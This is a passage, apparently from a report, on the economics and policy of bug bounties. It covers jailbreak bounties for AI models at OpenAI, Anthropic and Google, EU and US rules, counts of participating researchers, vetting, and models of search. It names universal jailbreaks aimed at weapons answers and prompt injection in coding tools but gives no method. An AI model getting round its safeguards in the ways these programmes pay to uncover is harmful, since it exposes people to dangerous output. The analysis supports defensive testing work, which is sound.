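Of the 103 closed programmes that Walshe found on HackerOne in April 2020, few had closed for reasons that companies attributed to the bounty itself. In 34 cases the company had shut down. Five companies had decided that a public bounty did not suit them; four of these switched to unpaid disclosure and one, Alibaba, went private. Another three had paused because of the volume of reports. The companies gave no reason in 36 cases. Those programmes had received an average of 42 valid reports each, so a lack of interest from researchers is unlikely to be the cause, and some may well have closed because handling reports was too much work.

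### When several developers share a flaw

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, which weakens each company's incentive to pay for it. Suppose a fix is worth 60 to each of two developers and no researcher will do the work for less than 80. A developer that pays alone loses 20, so neither pays. If they paid together, they would gain 120 from the fix and be 40 better off after the reward.

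Suppose a fix is worth 60 to each of two developers and requires a reward of 80. If they split the reward, each pays 40 and gains 20 overall. Each would still prefer the other to pay the whole 80, since it would then gain 60. They can solve this by each promising to pay 40 only if the other does the same. Neither then has a reason to withdraw, because it would lose the fix and that gain of 20. With ten developers, each might expect the others to raise the money without it, which makes the agreement harder to maintain.

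Developers can underpay for discoveries even when one of them is willing to act alone. If a fix cost 80 and were worth 100 to each of two developers, one would pay for it and the other would benefit for free. But neither would pay 150 for a harder discovery, even if it were worth 200 to them combined.

In practice, a fix bought by one developer often doesn't reach the other, although the example assumes it does. Longpre and colleagues found little sharing of flaw reports, especially between AI developers. Eight of the 12 systems they studied, including the Anthropic and Google bounties and OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd, provide for some coordination with other organisations, but recipients do not pass reports on by default.

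A researcher can avoid the problem by reporting the flaw to each developer separately. If each pays 40, the researcher receives the necessary 80 and the developers don't need to agree on anything. This works only if both programmes accept the flaw, the second doesn't dismiss it as already known, and the first hasn't bound the researcher to secrecy. Jailbreaks often fail the first condition because most policies that mention them exclude them. If the first developer warned the second, the second could fix the flaw without paying, and the researcher would lose half the income. Developers that agree to share reports therefore need to share the rewards as well.

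Larger rewards don't always lead to fixes. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language-processing models that one invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt the models. The companies gave little response, and most did not fix the flaw at the time. A larger reward could not have helped, since the companies already had the information. Some developers evidently value a fix at much less than the 60 in the example.

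OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* sets out how it reports flaws it finds in other companies' products, preferably through a private channel. OpenAI generally does not take part in bounty programmes, so the other company usually gets the information free. In certain circumstances, OpenAI may also inform third parties without that company's consent. The policy does not guarantee that a rival will hear about a jailbreak that an outsider reports to OpenAI.

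Another solution is for an outside funder to pay the bounties. The European Commission funded temporary bounties on HackerOne for six open-source programs that many organisations use but none has much reason to fund alone. Researchers found 89 vulnerabilities in three of the programs, including the media player VLC, for just over $70,000, or about $800 each. Two of the others had no resolved reports. A similar fund could reward jailbreaks that work on many models, although developers would still have to fix the flaws.

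### Laws and voluntary commitments

Governments can influence these decisions by requiring developers to provide a reporting channel or by penalising those that ignore reports. The rules so far mostly concern channels and impose few penalties for ignoring reports.

#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must have a policy for receiving and handling vulnerability reports. They must also provide a single point of contact that does not rely only on automated tools.

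A separate duty to notify the authorities has applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to the designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, this duty should not cover vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. If it did, every valid bounty report could trigger the 24-hour deadline, giving companies a new reason not to invite reports.

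The Act does not require manufacturers to pay bounties, but its recitals say they should be able to, partly because vulnerabilities can fetch high prices on the black market. It encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but does not protect researchers directly. Researchers should also be able to report through a national response team, anonymously if they wish. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) notes that the Act changes how public bodies coordinate disclosure as well as what vendors must do.

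The Act only partly covers AI. Its recitals mention data poisoning and adversarial attacks on high-risk AI systems, and a prompt injection that leaks private data from a coding tool would plausibly count as a vulnerability. A chatbot's advice on making a weapon probably would not, because the Act addresses cybersecurity and leaves other safety risks to other laws. The Act is also better suited to software that people install than to services they use only through a website.

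One provision requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component made by someone else to tell the maker and share any fix it has developed. If two AI products use the same faulty open-source library, one company's discovery can lead to a repair for both. The duty doesn't apply when the same jailbreak works on two separately built models, since neither model is a component of the other.

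#### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further on AI but covers fewer companies. The independent experts who led the drafting describe the general-purpose AI (GPAI) code as voluntary in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. It gives developers one way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

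The code calls for secure channels for third parties to report security issues. It also lists bounties for testing public-facing systems, but only "as appropriate", and a signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. Bounties and anonymous reporting channels are also two of the code's 11 example methods for monitoring a model after release. A signatory could therefore comply without paying an outside researcher.

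The protection for researchers is stronger, but it covers only independent external evaluators. Signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Signatories may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

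Anthropic would need to rely on that exception for its secrecy rule on biological jailbreaks if the programme's participants counted as external evaluators. People who find a flaw without having been selected have a place to report security issues under the code, but no comparable promise against retaliation.

HackerOne pressed for disclosure and bounty measures while the EU's GPAI Code of Practice was being drafted. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, written for the company, Booth and Woolslayer say that the final text reflects many of HackerOne's recommendations.

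#### American commitments and state law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, including unsafe behaviour, or to add those systems to existing bounties. This is a more direct promise of rewards than either European text contains. But the commitments set no minimum reward and no penalty for breaking the promise, and they gave researchers no legal protection.

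California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. These are serious events, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, so most flaws that researchers find would not qualify. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require developers to accept reports from outsiders, pay for them or refrain from suing.

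| Measure | Channel for outside reports | Payment | Protection for outside researchers | Programme known to have opened because of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Required from December 2027 | Optional | Left to member states | None |
| EU code of practice | Secure channel for security issues, or an equivalent measure | Optional | Selected external evaluators only | None |
| White House commitments | Promised through bounties, contests or prizes | Promised, with no minimum | None | None, though Anthropic cited them |
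| California's frontier AI law | State channel for critical incidents | None | None | None |

Anthropic comes closest to crediting one of these measures. When it expanded its model-safety bounty in August 2024, it described the programme as in line with the White House commitments, though it might have expanded it without them. The dates are also hard to interpret. The rise in AI-related policy changes that Piao and colleagues recorded in 2024 followed both the White House commitments and the rapid spread of AI products after ChatGPT. The rise came before the EU published its code and well before the Cyber Resilience Act's duties applied, so those rules could have contributed only if companies acted in anticipation of them.

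## How many researchers take part?

The number of participants in a programme depends on what counts as taking part. Registrations give the largest number, because registering on a bounty platform takes little effort and commits a researcher to nothing. Fewer people submit a report, fewer still submit a valid one, and an even smaller group gets paid, since duplicates usually earn nothing. Platforms tend to advertise registrations, while Google and Microsoft announce how many people they paid. Nearly all these figures come from companies describing their own programmes, which they have an interest in making look popular with researchers.

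### From registering to a valid report

The best outside count is in Walshe's thesis and covers ordinary software on Bugcrowd, which claimed more than 200,000 users in early 2021. To find out how many of them had ever found anything, Walshe used the "Hall of Fame" pages where each public programme listed everyone who had sent it a valid report, in some cases including duplicates. Across all 129 public programmes, he found 6,813 people with a usable profile. About 35 percent of the entries on a typical page were anonymous, so he estimated that there were another 3,717 people. Together, the two groups make up roughly 5 percent of the advertised accounts.

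Walshe describes the 5 percent as the accounts that had participated, but the pages list only people who succeeded in public programmes. They omit anyone who searched and found nothing, submitted only invalid reports, or worked only in private programmes. More than 5 percent of the account holders must have tried, though only Bugcrowd could say how many.

Many of the people who had succeeded had since stopped. Walshe estimated that 95 percent of next reports arrive within 289 days of the previous one, so he counted anyone silent for longer as having left. By that rule, 2,610 of the 6,813 had left. If the anonymous researchers left at the same rate, about 6,500 people were still active, or 3 percent of the number Bugcrowd advertised. The true number was probably lower, because the rule can't detect departures from accounts less than 289 days old. Among accounts more than about four years old,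 64 percent had gone quiet.

The gap was wider when OpenAI opened its security bounty on the same platform in April 2023. More than 4,500 researchers had signed up by mid-June, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, and OpenAI had accepted 50 vulnerabilities. Even if a different person found each one, only about one in 90 researchers who signed up had succeeded. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, called the response "noisy" and said it had attracted many people who would not normally join a bounty programme. Bugcrowd directed some of them to its training courses.

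Ellis also said there was less to find because OpenAI was a young company with few systems exposed to the internet, whereas an old car maker might have accumulated hundreds through decades of acquisitions. A low ratio of findings to sign-ups can therefore mean that the researchers are inexperienced or that there is little for them to find, and a developer can't tell which from the ratio alone.

### Open programmes at the large developers

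#### OpenAI

OpenAI's later figures count rewarded reports, not people. Fortune (2023) found 14 accepted vulnerabilities on the day after the launch, more than a quarter of the total for the programme's first two months. The total had reached 209 by March 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, 2025) and 409 a year later (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*). OpenAI rewarded about as many reports in the third year as in the first two.

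That suggests growing participation but doesn't establish it, because 200 reports could come from 200 people or from 20. OpenAI also raised its top reward at the start of that year and kept adding products, so existing researchers may have had a stronger incentive to look for flaws and more products to examine.

OpenAI's separate safety bounty is much smaller. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports six rewards, with a recent average of $250, the programme's minimum. The post dates the programme's start to July 2025, although OpenAI announced it only in March 2026. Six rewards would be a poor result for most of a year but less worrying for a few months. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already robust, but it also considers that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets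 its rules narrowly to save money. The number of rejected reports would help to distinguish between these explanations. If hundreds of people had sent reports and OpenAI had rejected nearly all of them, the problem would lie in the rules or the quality of the reports, and more publicity would make it worse.

#### Google

Google publishes the number of researchers it pays. According to heise online's *Google*, it paid 660 researchers $11.8 million in 2024 and 747 researchers $17.1 million in 2025. The number of researchers rose by 13 percent and the total paid by 45 percent, so the average per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900.

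Only a small part of the $17 million Google paid in bug bounties in 2025 was for AI flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes more than $890,000, about 5 percent of the total, to Google's AI programme. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $890,000 as the total for all AI-related rewards, of which the dedicated AI programme paid $350,000. TechRadar's breakdown is more plausible because Google launched that programme only in October 2025 and had previously handled AI reports under its abuse programme. The 5 percent may still be too low, since Google also rewards flaws in the AI features of Chrome and Android through the programmes for those products.

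None of these reports gives the number of people who earned the AI rewards. If they earned the same average as Google's other researchers, $890,000 would pay about 39 people. If they earned less on average, there would be more of them, but they would still be a modest fraction of the 747 researchers.

Google began offering rewards for flaws in generative AI in October 2023. In the first year, it received just over 140 reports and paid a little more than $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to change something, which Google says is close to the rate across all its programmes. Academics and bounty hunters "consistently" told Google that they wanted it to accept more kinds of AI flaw, especially jailbreaks, so its rules excluded at least some potential participants.

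#### Microsoft

At Microsoft, by contrast, the number of paid researchers rose by 63 percent in a year, while the total paid rose by only about 18 percent. Microsoft (2025) announced that it had paid $17 million to 344 researchers from 59 countries, then a record. In the following year, which ended in June 2026, it paid just over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The average per researcher fell from $49,000 to about $36,000.

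A broader scope explains part of the change. Microsoft began to pay for reports of serious flaws in open-source and third-party components that its older programmes had excluded. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that this led to more than 300 additional reports and more than $800,000 in awards. The average was about $2,700 a report, a third of the average for all eligible reports. Broadening a programme's scope can evidently attract researchers, as money can, though some of them will find flaws worth less to the developer.

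eSecurity Planet also credits a sharp rise in reports driven by AI in the second half of the year. This seems to mean reports that people prepared with AI tools, so the figure says little about how many were looking for flaws in Microsoft's AI products. Microsoft's totals don't separate those products out.

The table sets these counts side by side. Apart from Walshe's estimate, all the figures come from the developers or their platforms.

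| Programme and period | People registered | People with a valid report | People paid | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, to January 2021 | Over 200,000 | About 10,500 in public programmes (Walshe) | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI security bounty, to mid-June 2023 | Over 4,500 | Not given | At most 50 | 50 accepted |
| OpenAI security bounty, to March 2026 | Not given | Not given | At most 409 | 409 rewarded |
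| Google, all programmes, 2024 | Not given | Not given | 660 | Not given |
| Google, all programmes, 2025 | Not given | Not given | 747 | Not given |
| Google Cloud only, 2025 | Not given | Not given | 143 | 1,774 processed |
| Microsoft, year announced in August 2025 | Not given | Not given | 344 | Over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Not given | Not given | 562 | 2,531 eligible |

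The table has no column for people who submitted a report because none of these sources gives that number, although it is the number a developer most needs to plan triage. Google Cloud processed about 12 reports for every researcher it paid, but the other figures don't show how many unpaid people submitted those reports.

Adding the rows together could count the same people more than once, since good researchers often work for several companies. Google's 747 and Microsoft's 562 could represent as few as 747 different people or as many as 1,309. This overlap matters a great deal in a market that needs many researchers, because two programmes that draw on the same few hundred people are competing for their time, and a third that attracts them may take reports away from the first two.

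Microsoft also maintains a list that could help outsiders count people with a valid report. Under rules that Microsoft (2019) revised in July 2026, a researcher with at least one valid submission of any severity can appear on it once a year. But researchers must opt in and choose a public name, so the list omits those who prefer to stay anonymous, as a third of Bugcrowd's successful researchers apparently did.

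### A few people find most of the flaws

On HackerOne in 2019, the 100 users with the highest reputation scores had submitted 40,690 of the platform's roughly 72,000 vulnerability reports, or 57 percent. The top five had submitted 7,121, almost a tenth of the total. At the time, HackerOne advertised that it had more than 200,000 hackers. Reputation rises with valid reports, so top-ranked users will have submitted many, but the ranking alone doesn't explain why these 100 submitted more reports than everyone else combined.

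If a developer's programme has 50 people with valid reports and five of them produce half the findings, losing those five would reduce its findings as much as losing the other 45. The number of participants therefore doesn't show how much a developer would lose if particular researchers left.

Walshe also examined how regularly people worked. He built a model in which a researcher is always in one of five states:

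- not yet started
- searching, which he assumed takes up to a week before each report
- submitting
- idle between reports
- gone for good

From each person's record on Bugcrowd, he estimated the chance of moving from one state to another and combined two of these chances into a single score for steadiness:

steadiness = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ chance of ending an idle spell + 1 ÷ chance of submitting again)

Both chances refer to the next period in the record, and a score of 1 means the researcher submits something in every period. Bugcrowd's top 100 researchers averaged 0.92, compared with 0.46 for all researchers.

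This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Bugcrowd shows activity by day or week for recent accounts but by year for the oldest, and 69 of the top 100 were in the yearly group, where one report in 12 months is enough to count as active. It is fairer to compare people whose records use the same period. Among those with quarterly records, someone in the top 100 who had submitted in one quarter had a 94 percent chance of submitting in the next, compared with 39 percent for the group as a whole. The leading researchers still worked far more steadily than the rest, many of whom sent reports in one or two periods after joining and then stopped.

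Earnings are concentrated too. Google's highest-paid researcher earned $811,000 in 2025, about 35 times the $22,900 average and nearly 5 percent of Google's total payouts. A researcher could earn $250,000, about 11 times the average, for a single exploit chain against Chrome. The typical paid researcher must therefore have earned less than the average, perhaps much less, but Google doesn't give the median.

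One reason is that rewards rise steeply with severity. In a sample of 3,000 published HackerOne reports, Walshe found that the average payment was $225 for a low-severity flaw and $7,924 for a critical one. Critical and high-severity reports made up 28 percent of the sample and, at the average payments, would account for about 78 percent of the money. Someone who can find only minor flaws may therefore earn much less than a specialist, even after submitting more reports.

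HackerOne says the gap is growing. In an article for Infosecurity Magazine, the company reported that researchers earned more than $47 million through its platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. It added that the increase was uneven because automated tools had made the easiest findings less valuable. HackerOne now prioritises reports from people with a good record, which may widen the gap by making newcomers wait longer for a reply.

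These figures cover either conventional software or all of a company's products together. Jailbreaks might be less concentrated, since anyone with patience and access to a chatbot can find one. They might just as well be more concentrated if the best techniques take months to develop.

### Can researchers live on bounties?

Walshe concluded that long-term participation was not viable for most hackers, because only a small share of accounts had a valid report and a large share of successful hackers later stopped. Neither figure measures income. Someone who used the platform to learn and then took a well-paid security job appears in his data as a dropout, just like someone who quit because the money ran out.

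Many researchers also never meant to earn a living this way. In a 2019 HackerOne survey, only 14 percent gave money as their main motive, while 57 percent gave other personal reasons, such as learning. Another 28 percent said they were acting for the good of others, though Walshe suspects this figure is inflated because people like to appear generous.

The prices support his conclusion more directly than the dropout rate does. HackerOne programmes paid about $540 per valid report on his figures, and a London software engineer earned about $51,700 a year. A researcher would need 96 valid reports a year, or nearly two a week, to match that salary. Bugcrowd's top 100 researchers had each made more than 193 valid reports over their whole careers, so someone who matched the salary for about two years would have been among the most productive researchers on the platform.

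A researcher with rare skills can still do well on a small number of findings, since seven critical reports a year would bring in more than the same salary. A $540 reward is also worth much more where the typical monthly wage is lower than that, and Walshe cites earlier work showing that people from countries with weaker economies make up a large part of the bounty workforce.

OpenAI's security bounty rewarded about 200 reports in the year to March 2026, with an average reward of about $591 in the final three months. If that average held all year, the programme paid out around $118,000, enough to cover a year's salary for two London engineers on the thesis's figures. Google's $890,000 for AI flaws would cover about 17. Some researchers will have earned bounties from several programmes, and one universal jailbreak now earns almost a year's salary. Even so, hardly anyone could have made a career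 from public bounties on AI flaws at these two companies.

The programmes can still work, since a developer can get good reports from students, academics and employed professionals who look for flaws in their spare time. But these people can easily leave, so a slow reply or an unfair rejection is more likely to drive away someone who was earning $500 a year than someone who depends on the platform to pay their rent.

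### Invited programmes

*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), written for the bounty platform Intigriti, describes two formats between fully public and invitation-only programmes. A registered programme is visible only to people with an account on the platform and can require proof of identity. Anyone can see that an application programme exists, but only accepted applicants get the details.

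AI developers mostly select participants in their programmes for dangerous jailbreaks by application. Anthropic has run several rounds, which the forum post summarises. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A round in May 2025 raised the maximum to $25,000 and lasted about a week. People can join the current programme by application or invitation, but only if they can show relevant experience.

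OpenAI has also moved from short campaigns to a standing group. Its campaign for GPT-5.5 ran for about three months and offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of its biological safety questions. It was open to people with experience in AI red teaming (attacking a system to test it), security or biosecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. It may also pay smaller sums for partial success.

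A standing programme should be better for participation than a series of campaigns, because a researcher who needs four months to develop a technique can't use it in a three-month campaign, and each new campaign has to recruit again. OpenAI lets applicants to the GPT-5.5 round carry their applications over, which removes one small obstacle.

#### What vetting tests

OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. They must already have a ChatGPT account, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The application is quick to complete, but it measures credentials more than the ability to break a model. A biosecurity lecturer can describe suitable experience in two sentences, while a self-taught jailbreaker whose best work is on an anonymous social media account may have trouble proving theirs.

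The forum post suggests a more direct test. A developer could give applicants a practice system containing nothing sensitive, watch how they attack it and ask them to explain how their strategy changed. A language model could do the first grading. Anyone who performed well could then sign the agreement and move to the real target. This would take more work to set up than a form, and the grading model might favour people who describe their methods well over people whose methods work. But it would give unknown researchers a chance to take part and show the developer how applicants work, which it can't learn from an employer's name.

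Vetting lets a developer control who receives its list of test questions, who is paid to extract dangerous answers, and who is bound to keep quiet afterwards. It can't stop a rejected applicant from attacking a model that is already on sale, as GPT-5.5 was. These controls improve safety in tests involving biological weapons, but much less in tests for jailbreaks that produce insults, where vetting would reduce participation for little gain.

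At the end of its first year of AI rewards, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other flaws that its public programme excluded. Grants could suit academics better than prizes because they would know in advance that their work was funded. Grants also let the developer study a type of flaw before promising to pay everyone who reports one. The drawback is that Google decides who is worth funding.

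Anthropic and OpenAI explain in their programme terms how to apply, but not how many researchers they have admitted. Applicants therefore can't judge the competition for a $50,000 prize, and when a model withstands testing, outsiders can't tell whether ten people or a thousand tested it. The companies could publish the numbers of applicants, active participants and hours spent without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

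### Short events

A contest or live event gathers researchers in one place, or on one target, for a limited time. Google held four of its invitation-only bugSWAT events in 2025 and described them in its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Microsoft's Zero Day Quest began with a qualifying round, in which researchers submitted work to compete for a place at a live event. The 2025 contest focused on cloud services and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and Microsoft reported the results in *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025).

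| Event in 2025 | Main targets | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Tokyo, April | AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 |
| Google, Sunnyvale, June | Cloud | 130 | $1.6 million |
| Google, Las Vegas, August | Not given | 77 | $380,000 |
| Google, Mexico City, October | AI, Android, Cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 |
| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest | Copilot and cloud | Over 600 | Over $1.6 million |

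Neither company's summary gives the number of participants or the hours they worked. The report counts aren't quite comparable. Google says researchers filed more than 70 reports in Tokyo, whereas TechRadar calls them 70 valid reports. Microsoft's 600 are submissions, some of which it was still evaluating when it published the figure. By then it had paid out 40 percent of the $4 million it had offered.

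Google's four events paid about $2.9 million, or 17 percent of its rewards for the year. In Google's first full year of AI rewards, the public sent about 140 reports and earned about $50,000. Some months later, people invited to one of the four events, in Tokyo, sent half as many reports and earned eight times as much. If Google includes the Tokyo event in its AI total for 2025, the event accounts for 45 percent of that total.

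Some of the difference between the event and the open programme could be due to higher rewards at the event and Google having many more AI products by April 2025, rather than to the invited researchers' expertise. Researchers may also save a good finding for an event that they know is coming, in which case the ordinary programme would have received some of the event's reports anyway. A developer could check for this by comparing the number of reports from the same people in the months before and after the event.

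Events also have benefits that the table doesn't show. Staff and researchers can settle a dispute about severity in an hour when it might otherwise take weeks of messages. Google often struggled to reproduce AI flaws even from a clear video, so having the person who found the flaw in the room helps considerably. But an event covers only that month's products. Developers change their models and safeguards frequently, so a clean result in April is weak evidence about a model released in August.

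### Choosing between the formats

Parsons quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which thinks that open programmes encourage a variety of submissions, while invitation-only programmes make risks easier to manage. It suggests that a hybrid, in which anyone can take part and trusted testers get extra access, "may provide the best of both worlds".

Parsons adds that many researchers learn in public programmes, so the pool of people worth inviting would grow more slowly if every developer relied on invitations. Each developer might still expect to do best by inviting the few people who already have AI-security skills. If it admits beginners, it has to review their reports, while any developer can later recruit the ones who improve. Intigriti sells both public and invitation-only programmes, so it has no obvious reason to favour either, although it does gain from a larger supply of researchers.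 The argument seems right, and it implies that developers acting separately will probably offer too few places for beginners.

A large number of participants isn't always the aim, however. In its review of 2024, Google (2025) reported that fewer researchers had sent reports about Android and that submissions had fallen by 8 percent, yet the number of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities rose by 2 percent. Researchers told Google that Android had become harder to break. A mature product may need a small group of specialists who know it well, and a programme manager who tried to restore the old head count could end up paying for more reports of less value. (A new AI agent that few outsiders have examined is in a different position, because even a beginner may notice something that its developer missed.)

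For model-safety flaws, the hybrid is the most sensible default. Anyone could report a jailbreak and receive a small reward if it was valid and new, while vetted researchers would get the sensitive question sets and the large prizes. Anthropic came close to this in May 2025, when it opened a public form for universal jailbreaks alongside its invited round. It gave a single biological question as the test and promised to contact successful submitters within seven days, but it did not mention money on the form. Even a modest payment, with a possible invitation to the private programme, would give people a better reason to use the form.

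## How many researchers does a programme need?

A programme needs enough researchers for someone to find the flaws, but few enough that searching is worth their time. A simple model, with invented numbers and only one flaw at a time, illustrates how these aims conflict.

Suppose that N researchers look for the same flaw, that each has the same probability p of finding it, and that one person's success has no bearing on another's. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so

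chance that someone finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The developer pays a single reward, B, to the first person to report the flaw. If everyone is equally likely to be first, then

expected pay per researcher = B × [1 − (1 − p)^N] ÷ N

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), a theoretical paper on bounties, uses much the same set-up, with the prize going at random to one of the people who found the bug.

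The table gives the results for a reward of $10,000 and two flaws. Each researcher has a 5 percent chance of finding the easier one (p = 0.05) and a 0.5 percent chance of finding the harder one (p = 0.005).

| Researchers | Easier flaw: chance of discovery | Easier flaw: expected pay each | Harder flaw: chance of discovery | Harder flaw: expected pay each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | $401 | 5% | $49 |
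| 50 | 92% | $185 | 22% | $44 |
| 100 | 99% | $99 | 39% | $39 |

Fifty researchers are nearly enough for the easier flaw. Another 50 would raise the chance of discovery by only seven percentage points and cut each researcher's expected pay almost in half. Reviewers would also have more work. On average, N × p researchers find the flaw but only one earns the reward, so the expected number of duplicate reports would rise from 1.6 to 4.

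The developer would need about 460 researchers for a 90 percent chance of finding the harder flaw, so 100 are far too few. It would need about 45 for the same chance of finding the easier flaw. With 460 researchers, each could expect to earn only about $20.

A newcomer's expected pay comes mostly at the expense of the people already searching. The 51st person to look for the easier flaw can expect to earn $182. Only about $38 of that comes from a higher chance that anyone finds the flaw, and the rest would otherwise have gone to the other 50. A researcher can therefore have good reason to join a programme that gains almost nothing from having them.

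### Why a bigger crowd may not help

In the model so far, everyone searches whatever the pay. Oyama and colleagues assume instead that researchers join a programme until the expected payoff only just covers the cost of taking part. If searching for either flaw takes $150 worth of each person's time, up to 64 people would look for the easier one. Nobody would look for the harder one, because even a lone searcher could expect only $50.

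To get 460 people to look for the harder flaw, the developer would have to offer about $77,000, about ten times what it would take to get 45 people to look for the easier one. This overstates the problem, because someone testing a product usually looks for many flaws at once and can spread the cost over all of them. The calculation does not show whether researchers respond to pay in this way, but advertising a programme to more people is clearly no substitute for making the search worthwhile.

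Inviting more people can even make discovery less likely. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, 2023) showed this with a model in which searchers differ in ability. A crowd could, for example, deter a specialist. Suppose a specialist has a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw and would spend $4,500 worth of time on the search. Working alone for a $10,000 reward, the specialist expects $5,000 and takes part. The developer then admits 20 amateurs, each with a 2 percent chance of success and very low costs. The specialist would now share the chance of winning with any amateur who finds the same flaw, so the expected pay falls to about $4,100 and the specialist stays away. The amateurs together have only a 33 percent chance of finding the flaw, compared with the specialist's 50 percent.

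Records from Bugcrowd are consistent with this. In Zrahia and colleagues' study of openness, which covers 2012 to mid-2021, private programmes received half of all reports but 59 percent of the distinct vulnerabilities and 66 percent of the high-priority ones. However, participants in private programmes had already found, on average, about nine times as many distinct vulnerabilities as those in public ones. The difference may be due to who took part, and the comparison can't show how the same experts would have behaved in a crowd.

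### When researchers find the same things

The model's least realistic assumption is that researchers search independently. Suppose that 100 people look for the easier flaw, split evenly among five tools, and that everyone with the same tool gets the same result. If each tool has a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of discovery is 23 percent, compared with 99 percent for 100 independent searchers. When a tool finds the flaw, 20 people report it at once.

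People using similar tools now find the same bugs in ordinary software. In *Significant raise of reports*, a member of the Linux kernel's security list, posting as wtarreau (2026), wrote that the list was seeing duplicates every day, "something that never happened before", as different people found the same bug with the same or slightly different tools. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Nearly simultaneous reports are strong evidence that people are not searching independently, although the kernel list is not a bounty programme and its bugs are not flaws in AI systems.

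Using a wider range of AI tools might help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper did not test bug finding, so it is only suggestive here. But if the best models also tend to miss the same flaws, a developer would gain more from one person with an unusual method than from ten more people who each use a different AI tool.

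Slow repairs also cause duplicate reports, because people can keep finding a flaw until the developer fixes it. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) found a median resolution time of 52 days in its sample of HackerOne programmes. A flaw in a model that needs retraining could stay open for longer, and more people could find it and earn nothing.

### What happened when researchers flooded in

The pandemic provides a rare test of what happens when the number of researchers rises much faster than the number of places to search. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced Bug Bounty* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compares activity on Bugcrowd from March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021. The number of active researchers rose by 72 percent between spring 2019 and spring 2020, probably because many people had lost their jobs or were on leave.

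| Bugcrowd, March to May | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 |
| Valid reports | 9,525 | 25,864 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 3,444 | 4,232 |
| Valid reports to public programmes | 5,417 | 17,429 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities in public programmes | 1,109 | 1,145 |

The number of distinct vulnerabilities rose by 23 percent, slightly more than the previous year's 21 percent. In public programmes, where most newcomers had to start, 12,000 additional valid reports produced only 36 additional vulnerabilities. Of the valid reports to those programmes, 7 percent earned anything.

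About 53 percent of the reports from people who joined in spring 2020 were valid, compared with 32 percent for those who joined in the two previous springs. But others had usually reported the same flaws first, and people who joined at any time in 2020 earned money for only 7 percent of their valid reports that year. Thousands of people seem to have learned the same techniques and used them on the same few public targets, though the data don't record how anyone searched.

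People who joined in the spring of 2020 sent 89 percent fewer reports a year later, whereas earlier groups sent 43 to 62 percent fewer in their second year. Zrahia and colleagues point to the recovery in the job market as an explanation. Disappointment over unpaid work seems just as plausible, and the figures can't separate the two.

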